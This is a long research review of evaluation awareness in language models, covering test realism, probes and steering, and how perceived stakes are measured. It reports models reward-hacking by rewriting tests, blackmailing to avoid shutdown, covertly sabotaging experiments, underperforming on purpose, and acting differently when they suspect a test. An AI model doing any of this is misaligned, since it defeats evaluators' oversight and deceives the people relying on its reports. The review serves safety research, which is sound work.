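Long scenarios of this kind are common in safety tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested open-weight models in scenarios that give an agent (a model acting through software tools) the chance to misbehave. Most models almost never said they suspected a test. The paper reports that awareness "is driven by task plausibility rather than scenario realism", but its abstract defines neither term.

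*jcksanderson's shortform* gives an indirect account of what "scenario realism" and "task plausibility" mean, in a summary that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from the experimental sections of what appears to be the same paper. According to this summary, a task is implausible if its workflow is procedurally unrealistic, as in a scenario about a bystander's emergency that often aroused suspicion. A premise is implausible if the background is hard to believe, such as the unlikely override authority in a scenario about murder, which the models accepted at face value. Names, email formats and timestamps mattered less than how the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) framed the job. If this is right, "scenario realism" covers mostly materials, perhaps together with the premise, while "task plausibility" is about how the work proceeds. But this account is a model's reconstruction, reported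 second-hand, and the two scenarios must also differ in much besides plausibility.

In the workshop paper, removing instructions that told the models to reflect on their situation also eliminated awareness, even in capable models. Implausible tasks may therefore arouse suspicion mainly in models that have been prompted to think about their situation.

Souly and colleagues separated the task from the materials more cleanly. They took real sessions in which staff at their institute had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in a simulated environment that closely copied Claude Code. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Even with these closely matched materials, all the models they compared identified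 the evaluation more reliably when the simulated transcript contained an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Sabotage tasks also have higher stakes than ordinary coding, so implausibility may not be the only reason they were easier to identify.

### Rewriting a scheming test

In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, Ivanov (2025) tried to repair such a scenario by editing it, with only modest success. The work used Apollo Research's tests of whether a model will disable its own oversight. In a typical test, the model reads a company memo showing that management's goal conflicts with the one in its instructions. It also finds that it can edit the file controlling the monitoring that would shut it down.

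Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as a judge, estimated the probability that each test was an evaluation, and its estimates ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. An editor model then used the judge's reasoning to rewrite the test, keeping the conflict of goals and the details of the oversight, and the judge scored the new version. After three to five rounds, the scenarios barely worked as tests, and the judge's estimates were still in the same range.

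Ivanov next tried broader changes. The editor lengthened the prompts from 2,000–3,000 tokens to 8,000–12,000 by adding documents and irrelevant chatter. It also rewrote them so that the user changed goals halfway through, softened the dilemmas, and added jargon and typos. After two rounds of rewriting, these changes together lowered the estimates to between 0.80 and 0.90. The judge gave Ivanov's own real prompts for agents mostly 0.10 to 0.35.

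The judge's stated reasons suggest why editing achieved so little. The most frequent was a direct contradiction between the system prompt and later instructions (97%), followed by explicit threats to the AI (89%). The test depends on both. The judge also cited the materials, including suspicious file paths and technical details (43%). Other reasons did not concern plausibility. In 54% of cases, the judge mentioned a resemblance to attempts to manipulate a model, which has more to do with the user's intent.

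Stated reasons can be rationalisations. Ivanov gave better evidence in a reply to a reader, reporting that the judge began to treat the rewritten scenarios as real when the editor no longer had to preserve the conflict. This remark is informal and includes no numbers, but it describes a change to the scenario and its effect.

Readers also questioned the probabilities. One found in similar work that recent Claude models tended to answer either 0.7 to 0.9 or 0.1 to 0.3, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.83 might be more progress than it seems. Another noted that being asked "is this an evaluation?" is itself strong evidence of one. A third suggested that many real prompts are easy to recognise because they would be useless as tests. If so, the gap between Ivanov's tests and real prompts partly reflects the choice of real prompts.

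### How well people agree about "real"

Ivanov's method of questioning a judge resembles that of *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (2025), an interim report on models' "realness" beliefs. Three researchers each rated 198 chats and agent transcripts from 0 (obviously designed as an evaluation) to 1 (seemingly from real use), and treated the average of their ratings as the truth. They then questioned several models about each sample, using 162 different wordings, and averaged the answers.

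The researchers called these wordings "plausibility questions", but a typical one asks whether the interaction helps a real user or tests the AI. A multiple-choice question about the capital of France describes nothing implausible, but it should still score near 0. The study therefore measures beliefs about whether an interaction is an evaluation, and plausibility is one influence on those beliefs.

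The answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with the human average at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent transcripts. The human raters agreed less with one another. *Do models know when they are being evaluated* reports correlations between raters of 0.38 to 0.60 for chats and 0.48 to 0.67 for agent transcripts. A model can agree with the raters' average better than the raters agree among themselves because averaging cancels some of each person's quirks. If every pair of raters correlated at 0.5, the standard formula would give the average of three a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. A model that captured exactly what the raters had in common would then correlate with their average at √0.75, or about 0.87.

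The modest agreement matters more for what "real" means, because three people working on the same project with the same instructions often disagreed about how real a transcript looked. They may have weighed the levels differently, with one marking down a fake file path and another a contrived request. Because there were only three raters, and they also designed the study, it is uncertain how much people in general would agree.

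The researchers also had a model tag each sample for features such as typos, then used a regression to find which features predicted the "realness" that models reported. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of an evaluation, while typos made a chat seem real. Agent transcripts seemed less real when they contained placeholder paths and more real when requirements changed midway. Ethical content lowered the score in both chats and agent transcripts. A formal system prompt made agent transcripts seem more real and chats less real. The researchers attribute this to a quirk of the "real" agent data, some of which they had to generate themselves.

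The wording of the question can matter as much as the transcript. A commenter tried two of the questions on Anthropic's internal Claude Code traffic. With one, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 sampled prompts real on all three attempts, and the remaining six looked as if they might be internal tests. The other question, which asks the model to act as an auditor looking for synthetic conversations, produced far more false alarms.

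### Strange but real deployments

A real transcript can deserve a low plausibility score. *AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations* argues that critics who call safety tests unrealistic underestimate how strange ordinary use has become. The "Ralph Wiggum loop", a popular technique, uses a short script to feed a coding agent the same prompt repeatedly until the job is done, often overnight with nobody watching. A system prompt for Google's Gemini command-line tool states in capital letters that following its guidelines is critical. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, during internal use, set a variable called DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED, a name that a reviewer would probably have removed from an invented test because it made the test look artificial.

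Like the critics, models can mistake a real situation for a fake one because it seems implausible. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, it accused him of fabricating evidence. He was right about the year, but it was implausible given what the model had learned in training.

Testers who removed everything odd from their scenarios would leave the odder deployments untested. A commenter expects such deployments to become more common because developers increasingly use software to optimise their prompts, and optimised prompts tend to be weird.

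However, the post collects examples and gives few rates. It shows that strange deployments exist, but not how common they are compared with strange tests, and that comparison determines how much strangeness should count as evidence of a test. Its examples also mostly involve pressure, autonomy and faulty software. They are less like Ivanov's scenarios, in which a memo, a threat and an editable monitoring file all appear in one prompt.

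### Realism win rate

The most direct study of materials is *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. It uses Petri, an auditing tool in which one model (the auditor) simulates users and software to test another (the target). The auditor normally has to invent system prompts, tools and code, but the researchers gave it a library of real ones.

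The *realism win rate* measures the effect. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sees an audit transcript next to a transcript of real use and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. An audit that beats 8 out of 25 real transcripts has a win rate of 32%, and 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the two apart.

In each of five scenarios, the auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix code that was failing a test and told it not to change the test. No correction to the code could make the test pass, so the model could succeed only by cheating (*reward hacking*), for example by rewriting the test. Across 50 audits, real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

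The first result is good evidence that real materials make an audit harder to spot, although the judge still identified about two in three. The second is much weaker evidence that realism doesn't affect behaviour. With 50 audits in each condition and a hack rate near one half, the 95% margin of error on a difference would be about 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect. When Kissane and colleagues repeated it on Claude Sonnet 3.7, reward hacking rose slightly in the more realistic audits, with wide error bars. They also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, in a test, and a win rate of 32.8% may be far from that threshold. The win rate also comes from a judge comparing finished transcripts, whereas the target saw only one conversation, as it unfolded, and was not asked to look for a test.

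The win rate depends partly on how the transcripts are presented. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon found that judges favour whichever transcript comes second. On audits about shutdown and scheming, putting the audit second instead of first raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. When the same judges scored each transcript alone, every audit scored below every real transcript, which implies a win rate of 0%. When Sonnet 4.5 compared them in pairs, with the order balanced, the audits' win rate was 28% to 45%. Such a bias would affect audits with and without real materials, so it doesn't obviously explain the rise that Kissane and colleagues found, but it does make the 32.8% figure hard to interpret on its own.

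Win rates also depend on which real transcripts are used for comparison. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which the target learns it will soon be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, and compared these audits with a mixture of real coding sessions, harmful requests and conversations with vulnerable users. Adding real materials to the original scenario left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and realistic raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. When the judge compared real transcripts with one another, it tended to pick the harmful requests as the tests. So Sonnet 4.5 can mistake a real request for an artificial one just because the request is harmful or strange, though Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

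*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a design that reduces this problem. Its audits continue from real sessions. Its comparison set of 30 real sessions includes 10 in which the model misbehaved, so misbehaviour alone does not identify an audit. It also compares each audit's win rate with the win rate of the session it continues. If a strange but real session already scores low, the audit should score about as low, and only a further drop counts against the simulation.

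## Evaluation: whether the model thinks it is being tested, and for what

Realism win rates measure a judge's suspicions, but the model being tested may have its own. The hospital's hiring assistant might believe that its situation is *contrived*, with an invented hospital and letter. It might also believe that somebody is *testing* it, in which case it may have a view about *what the test measures* and expect somebody to *grade* its answer.

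A model can hold some of these beliefs without the others. A novelist's role-play is contrived, but it is not a test. If a hospital puts a known forgery into its live system to check the assistant, it is running a test in a real setting. A model can also be certain that it is being tested without knowing what the test measures. An ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up button grades an answer without running a test.

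The assistant's belief about what the test measures probably has the most effect on its behaviour. It passes a test of integrity by reporting the forgery, but it might pass a test of persuasive writing by improving the letter.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the term *frame awareness* for the broadest of these beliefs, that a situation is not exactly as presented. This includes both tests and a real user's invitation to role-play. Researchers seldom measure separately whether a model expects to be graded, and usually count that expectation as a strong form of evaluation awareness.

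### Reading awareness from activations

Asking a model whether it suspects a test can itself suggest one, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead. They trained a probe on each of six sets of contrasting examples at each of the model's 80 layers, and kept the best layer for each set. The probe they chose had an AUROC of 0.816 on a dataset of testing and deployment prompts. A random direction scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its number of special characters scored just under 0.6. The 0.816 is slightly inflated because they used the same dataset to choose the layer.

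Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on four sets of prompts that other researchers use to test models for deception. It classified all the prompts in one set, about insider trading, as tests, along with 94%, 81% and 37% of the prompts in the other three. They suggest that the last figure is lower because the prompts in that set are short and resemble real situations. They conclude that many safety tests may already look artificial to models.

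Two of their observations complicate that conclusion. The probe also gave test-like readings to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark items, which is the formatting problem that Devbunova later isolated. In scripted dialogues, its readings tended to be more test-like when the assistant deceived someone than when it was honest, so the probe may respond partly to misconduct.

Reading a property from activations is also easier than using it to control behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They also steered with *features*, directions that a separate algorithm finds and labels. The best feature recovered 25%, but one for Japanese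 emoticons recovered about 22%, so this gain was not specific to evaluation awareness.

The results above all come from a single model. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law. The August 2026 study *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares what models' activations contain with what the models write, using six models from four families with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

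Its probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task and differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" versus "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The researchers tested the resulting direction on messages from real users and on items from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they have reason to think false.

The probe succeeded in all six models when measured at each model's best layer. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below chance, which means the direction ranked benchmark items as the more deployment-like prompts. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest. Random directions did worse than the probe, so the result isn't a generic property of activations.

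The researchers argue that superficial features are unlikely to dominate the probe, because the 16 pairs match in style, length and topic. This matching controls for those features when the direction is built, but not when it is tested, since MASK items and user messages still differ in all three. If a model associates the word "evaluator" with formal, self-contained questions, the probe could still be sorting by style, as Devbunova's first probe did.

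### What models write

The text that models produce is the other main source of evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* had each model answer 1,000 MASK prompts three times, with its reasoning visible where possible. GPT-5.4 scored each output from 0 to 3, where 1 meant weak or ambiguous signs of awareness, 2 meant explicit awareness, and 3 meant that the model adapted its answer strategically.

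Nearly all the outputs scored 0. The share that scored higher ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B, and most of those outputs scored only 1. The judge was told to pick the lower score when in doubt. Outputs were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so some long chains of reasoning may have been cut off before the model mentioned a test.

The researchers next checked whether the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were also the ones that led models to mention a test. The rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.19 in every model at every layer. They take this as evidence that what models represent differs from what they write.

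The low correlation is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because it could never have come near 1. When almost every output scores 0, there is little variation for the probe to predict. Suppose a share q of outputs score above 0, and the probe ranks exactly those outputs highest. If all scores above 0 count alike, the rank correlation is √(3q(1 − q)). For Qwen3-32B, q was 0.0527, so a perfect probe would reach only about 0.39, roughly twice the actual peak of 0.188. For Nemotron3-49B the ceiling is about 0.07. But the best random directions reached 0.134 in Qwen3-32B and did better than the probe in four of the six models, so the data still don't show much of a link.

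Steering gave a clearer result. Pushing activations towards the "evaluator" side raised the average judge score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. The direction can evidently affect what these models write about tests. But it comes from prompts that mention an AI evaluator, so steering may just make the models more likely to write about evaluation.

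It is also hard to interpret a model's silence about whether it is being tested. A reply in the discussion of Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* notes that models rarely state that they are in deployment. Kimi K2.5 sometimes writes that a request is genuine, but usually only after expressing doubt. Aranguri proposes a third source of evidence, the logits, which are the scores a model converts into probabilities for each possible next token.

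A fourth way to detect evaluation awareness is to look at the model's behaviour. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses models that other researchers had trained to believe they should add type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code when somebody is evaluating them. Extra type hints therefore indicate awareness even if the model's reasoning never mentions a test. The method works only for models trained to have such a habit, so it can help to calibrate other methods but can't show how often ordinary models recognise a test without saying so.

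*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives evidence that a model can recognise a test without saying so. Steering along a probe for the implicit context made models behave more as they do in evaluations, without a proportional rise in remarks about tests. The paper also reports that such remarks, once made, reinforce the change in behaviour. Feng and colleagues therefore treat recognising a test, saying so and acting on it as separate, and do not assume that suppressing the remarks removes the recognition.

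### What Gemini took its tests to be

Google DeepMind found that Gemini often did not behave better when it noticed a test, contrary to what many researchers expect. The study used three public environments in which a model can reach its goal by acting unethically.

| Environment | What the model faces | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| ODCV-Bench | 40 workplace tasks, each in two versions, that conflict with ethics. In one, a clinic must pass an audit and some patient data are missing. | 400 |
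| Secret Number | A number to guess from unreliable hints, with the answer in a file that the model can open. | 60 |
| Agentic Misalignment | An email assistant learns that an executive will wipe it within minutes, and that he is having an affair. | 100 |

Secret Number is close to impossible to solve honestly. The model has 15 guesses to find a number from 1 to 1,024, and after each wrong guess a program tells it whether to go higher or lower. Ten reliable hints would be enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But 30% of the hints are wrong, so each carries only about 12% as much information as a reliable one, and fifteen of them carry less information than two reliable hints. In one version, the prompt says that the model may give up and submit −1. Gemini cheated somewhat less in this version, but still often.

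A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read Gemini's full reasoning and rated its frame awareness from 0 to 5. A 0 meant that Gemini reasoned entirely within the scenario, and a 1 meant that it showed faint, ambiguous signs of awareness. From 2 upwards the awareness was clear, though at 2 it was fleeting and barely affected Gemini's approach. A 5 meant that Gemini treated the scenario as wholly unreal or only as a means to an end. The judge looked mainly for language implying that the scenario had a designer, such as "this is designed to test whether", and didn't count phrases like "the prompt says".

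Gemini's rate of unethical behaviour was hardly lower in the runs that scored 2 or more than in all its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in all three environments, but the awareness judge could not assess these two models because only summaries of their reasoning were available.

The judge also sorted Gemini's aware runs by the kind of situation that Gemini seemed to perceive.

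| Perceived situation | What the reasoning treats the scenario as | Unethical actions, compared with Gemini's overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial trap | A jailbreak attempt, or bait for a safety violation | Fewer |
| Safety evaluation | A test of ethics or safety | Fewer |
| Puzzle or capability challenge | A problem with an intended trick or loophole | More |
| Simulation | A role-play, story or sandbox without real consequences | More |

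In one run of the blackmail scenario, Gemini treated the situation as a puzzle. It listed the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive, and concluded that blackmail was "undeniably" the solution. In another run, it reasoned that if this was a safety evaluation, the aligned choice was to accept being shut down. Both runs had the same signs that the scenario was contrived, but Gemini's reasoning differed about the purpose.

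The simulation category combines two of this report's variables, fictionality and evaluation, with the belief that there will be no real consequences. The situations it covers differ in who invented them and why. A role-play may have a real user who wants a story, while a sandbox may have no user.

All of this evidence is correlational, and Google DeepMind says that it offers no direct causal evidence. The mix of environments could also explain the correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model cheats in 60% of Secret Number runs and blackmails in 20% of email runs, whatever it believes. If it usually calls the first a puzzle and the second a safety test, the pooled results will show more misconduct when it believes it is solving a puzzle, even though its beliefs make no difference. This concern is realistic because the Secret Number prompt states that the problem "measures your algorithmic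 reasoning ability" and that the answer will get a pass or fail. A model that concludes it is taking a capability test is right, although the prompt also forbids cheating.

The ratings are also not independent of each other. The ethics judge saw Gemini's reasoning and had instructions to excuse an action if Gemini had plausibly misread the task. That instruction should have lowered the count of unethical actions in perceived puzzles, so it can't easily explain why the count was higher. But a sentence about a clever trick in Gemini's reasoning could have affected both ratings. The researchers reviewed many of the classifications by hand and got similar results when GPT-5.4 judged a sample. They also note that Gemini 3.1 Pro's awareness was mostly of the safety and puzzle kinds, so the results for traps and simulations rest on fewer cases.

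Gemini may instead decide to cheat and then write "this is a puzzle" as an excuse. Google DeepMind finds this unlikely as a strategy, because the model fails the test whatever it writes, and it would have to expect researchers to read its reasoning and forgive it. However, an excuse need not be strategic. In one run, Gemini drafted the blackmail email before describing the prompt as an AI safety sandbox and sending the email, so the stated belief came after the choice. In an ODCV-Bench run, it called the task an AI ethics test, manipulated the data anyway and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle". A single label for a run can't capture a belief that changes like this during it.

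Whatever its cause, the pattern affects what evaluators can conclude from a test. If suspicion of being tested only ever improved behaviour, the rate of misconduct in a test would be a minimum for the rate in deployment. But if some kinds of suspicion go with worse behaviour, the rate in deployment could be higher or lower than in the test. Google DeepMind adds that a model prone to treating dilemmas as puzzles might also do so in deployment, when a real situation resembles a puzzle.

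### Claude and Gemini in scenarios of blackmail and sabotage

The blackmail scenario is a variant of one from a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. Google DeepMind removed instructions that it thought pushed the model towards scheming, including encouragement to work independently of the user.

Unlike Gemini, a Claude Opus model misbehaved less when it mentioned being tested and more when researchers used steering to suppress such remarks, according to evidence from Anthropic that Google DeepMind cites. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers steered the model against features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content, it mentioned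 tests less and misbehaved more. The feature for fake or suspicious content is closer to the belief that something is contrived than to the belief that somebody is testing the model, so the experiment doesn't show which belief changed the model's behaviour.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research agents that had objected to an experiment and could secretly alter it. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%).

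The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from about 32% to 81% for the first group and from 22% to 78% for the second. Lynch and colleagues call the split weak evidence either way. They find it striking, though, that Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test most often and was almost the only model to sabotage covertly. Recognizing that the situation was artificial might explain both, but with so few models it could also be a coincidence.

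### Capability tests and safety tests in Qwen3-32B

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*) distinguished between different beliefs a model can have about what a test is for. They used a simpler setting, where the model can only comply with a harmful request or refuse it. They took 55 requests from the FORTRESS safety dataset, chosen because they made Qwen3-32B unusually likely to mention being tested, and ran each one 500 times.

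GPT-5-mini classified the model's reasoning, and its labels agreed well with blind human grading. Reasoning counted as capability-test awareness if the model thought the user was testing what it *can* do, such as following complicated instructions, and as safety-test awareness if it thought the user was testing what it *will* do. Deliberating about whether to refuse counted only if the model thought the user was testing whether it would refuse.

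| What the reasoning says about a test | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| It tests capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| It tests safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| It tests both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| It is a test, with no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Zhuang and Aranguri compared runs of the same requests and found that the model complied 57% of the time after capability wording and 25% after safety wording, a gap of 32 percentage points. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness widened the gap to 46 points, and steering it away narrowed the gap to 24. A single measure of evaluation awareness would average over these differences. Steering towards awareness also cut the share of aware runs with only safety wording from 44% to 19% and roughly doubled the share with only capability wording.

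Qwen3-32B refused nearly as often when it mentioned a test without giving a purpose as when it mentioned a safety test. With requests this harmful, it may treat an unspecified test as a safety test. It may also have been about to refuse anyway and mentioned the test only in passing.

To test whether the wording itself matters, the researchers took, for each of 52 requests, one run in which the model had not mentioned a test. They replaced a sentence at a random point in its reasoning with one of 11 short passages, such as "Wait, the user might be testing my boundaries", and let the model continue 50 times. They compared each passage with the generic version, "Wait, the user might be testing me", after which the model refused 58.7% of the time.

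Ten of the 11 passages changed the refusal rate in the predicted direction. Four of the five capability passages lowered it, and "my ability to follow complex instructions" had the strongest effect, lowering it to 48.8%. The fifth, about whether the model "can generate such content", was the exception and raised it by about 3 points. All six safety passages raised the refusal rate, which reached 70.7% with "my ability to refuse". A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed similar trends and the same exception.

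These results are causal evidence that the wording matters, but weaker evidence that the model's belief about being tested does. The two safety passages with large effects explicitly mention refusing and harmful content, and the researchers concede that the first is an obvious nudge to refuse. The other four raised refusals by only 1.7 to 3.0 points over the generic version, and three of those increases were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The capability passages are more persuasive evidence because most of them don't mention harm or refusal.

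The effect was also uneven across requests. The strongest capability passage and the strongest safety passage differed by 21.9 points on average. Without the 21 most influential requests, the difference fell to 4.6 points.

Both Gemini and Qwen3-32B behaved more safely when they suspected a safety test than when they suspected a capability test. But Gemini acted unethically more often than its average when it perceived a puzzle, while Qwen3-32B refused harmful requests somewhat more often when it mentioned a capability test than when it mentioned no test. The tasks may explain this difference. In Secret Number and the blackmail scenario, acting unethically can be a clever way to solve the puzzle, whereas a harmful request to a chatbot contains no puzzle to solve.

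### The effect on safety scores

Researchers disagree about how much verbalised awareness distorts safety results. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, summarise work by UK AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models more often mention being tested and that this inflates measured safety. They add that such remarks roughly doubled between OLMo-3-32B-Think and its successor, version 3.1, which had the same training data and differed only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI also states that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

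Others doubt that the remarks matter much, and the results for Gemini give them some support. Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. Let a be the share of runs in which a model mentions a test, r₁ its refusal rate in those runs, and r₀ its refusal rate in the rest. If mentioning a test caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall refusal rate by:

a × (r₁ − r₀)

In Zhuang and Aranguri's data for 52 requests, the model mentioned a test in 37% of runs. It refused in 63.3% of those runs and 36.3% of the others. If awareness of the test caused this 27-point difference, it would inflate the overall refusal rate by 0.37 × 27, or about 10 points. That is a large error for a safety score, but the requests were selected for producing awareness. In the MASK experiment, at most 6.1% of any model's outputs showed even weak signs of awareness, so the same 27-point difference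 would change an overall rate by less than 2 points. One study can therefore correctly find a large difference between runs with and without awareness, while another correctly finds a small effect on the overall rate.

How often models mention tests therefore matters as much as how they react. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. It also reports that Claude Mythos has shown evaluation-aware behaviour with no sign of it in its reasoning. A calculation based on how often models mention tests would miss such cases.

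The calculation also assumes that the remark causes the refusal, and the evidence for this differs between models. Goodfire and UK AISI found earlier that in Kimi K2.5, the sentence about being tested itself caused the change in compliance. Zhuang and Aranguri tried the same method on Qwen3-32B, cutting off the reasoning just before such a sentence and letting the model continue. In 66% of the continuations, the model wrote another such remark, more than half the time in the first sentence. They infer that the prompt and the earlier reasoning had already disposed the model to mention a test. Deleting the sentence is therefore a poor way to estimate what Qwen3-32B would do if it suspected nothing. Abdelnabi and Salem instead changed the activations directly and found that the effect on compliance differed between models.

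## Stakes: how much would follow from the action

A model that suspects it is being tested may also conclude that nothing serious depends on its answer. This conclusion about stakes can be wrong even when the suspicion is right, for example if the test uses live software.

*Stated stakes* are what depends on the answer, according to the prompt. *In-story stakes* are what the characters stand to gain or lose, and *actual stakes* are what the answer will change in the world. Actual stakes can be low when a request is real and high when it is framed as fiction.

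| Request | Stated stakes | In-story stakes | Actual stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants a forged reference for a dog-walking job | Low | None | Low |
| A novelist wants a scene in which a forged reference leads to a patient's death | Low (a chapter) | High | Low |
| The novelist also wants a method that would really get past a hospital's checks | Low (a chapter) | High | High, if readers use it |
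| A user claims that lives depend on a crossword answer | High | None | Low |

A model can estimate the actual stakes only from its input. Experimenters usually vary the stated or in-story stakes, while the actual stakes stay close to zero.

"High stakes" also combines four properties of a possible harm:

- *Size.* A dishonest cashier might steal ten pounds or ten thousand.
- *Probability.* The same forged letter is less likely to work at a hospital that telephones every referee.
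- *Reversibility.* A botched anaesthetic might numb a patient's hand for a week or for good.
- *Who bears it.* A cheat who loses his own licence has harmed himself, while a patient he injures never agreed to the risk.

### Training a probe for high stakes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues looked for stakes in a model's activations. They define a high-stakes interaction as one whose context indicates that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. This definition is closest to stated stakes, and it combines the size of the consequences with their probability.

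GPT-4o wrote the training data. When the researchers asked it directly for examples, the results relied too much on words that gave away the stakes, so they split the work into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of user and "impact factor". In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste in the sea (high stakes), and another class loses interest in its compost (low stakes). GPT-4o then turned each situation into a message, varying the language, length, tone and style but keeping the two messages in a pair as similar as possible. It also scored each message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its own confidence. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7, a confidence below 8, or too many words that gave away the stakes, which left about 8,000 messages.

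The concept became broad enough that the impact factors include permanent harm and mass impact, but also "vague or incomplete information" and "stress-induced misjudgment", which make a mistake more likely without making it worse.

The researchers trained six kinds of probe on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. A message has many tokens, so each probe needs a rule for turning their activations into one score. The table applies the rules to an invented message whose five tokens score 0, 1, 5, 0 and −1.

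| Probe | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all tokens | 1.0 |
| Max | Highest token | 5.0 |
| Last token | Final token only | −1.0 |
| Max of rolling means | Highest average over neighbouring tokens (two here, 40 in the study) | 3.0 |
| Softmax | Average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight | 2.1 |
| Attention | Average with weights set by a second learned direction (here, half for the third token and an eighth for each of the others) | 2.5 |

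The researchers tested the probes on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and requests designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled these datasets. The mean, softmax and attention probes, which use every token, did best. The attention probe's average AUROC was 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on synthetic test messages. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones.

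These scores probably overstate the probe's performance, because the researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test data. The probe may also have partly learned GPT-4o's particular standard for high stakes. When McKenzie and colleagues labelled a small sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time but with one another only 78%, so the concept is vague.

Vocabulary explains some of the probe's success. A classifier that only counted words was right 88.9% of the time on the training data. The attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". But a classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probe on the six unfamiliar datasets, so the probe must have learned something beyond vocabulary.

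The probe may have learned to detect pressure. In the MASK benchmark, prompts that push a model to lie tended to be labeled higher-stakes than plain questions about what it believes. The labels also don't train the probe to distinguish a real emergency from one in a story, since some training messages are third-person statements or take a character's perspective.

Steering offers weak evidence that a direction for stakes can affect behaviour. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) reports that adding such a direction made advice on low-stakes matters more cautious, while subtracting it made advice on high-stakes matters more directive. With the direction added, the model told someone buying a laptop to consider their long-term financial goals. But when the question was about leaving a stable job to become an artist, the unsteered model recommended breaking up with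 an abusive partner. Results from a model that follows the question so poorly are little evidence of how other models weigh stakes.

### Changing the stated stakes

A more direct approach is to raise the stakes while leaving the right answer unchanged. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) did this with 12 models and scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security. Professional rules sometimes depend on severity. For example, a serious enough danger justifies breaking confidentiality. The paper therefore used low-stakes and high-stakes versions that fell on the same side of any such threshold.

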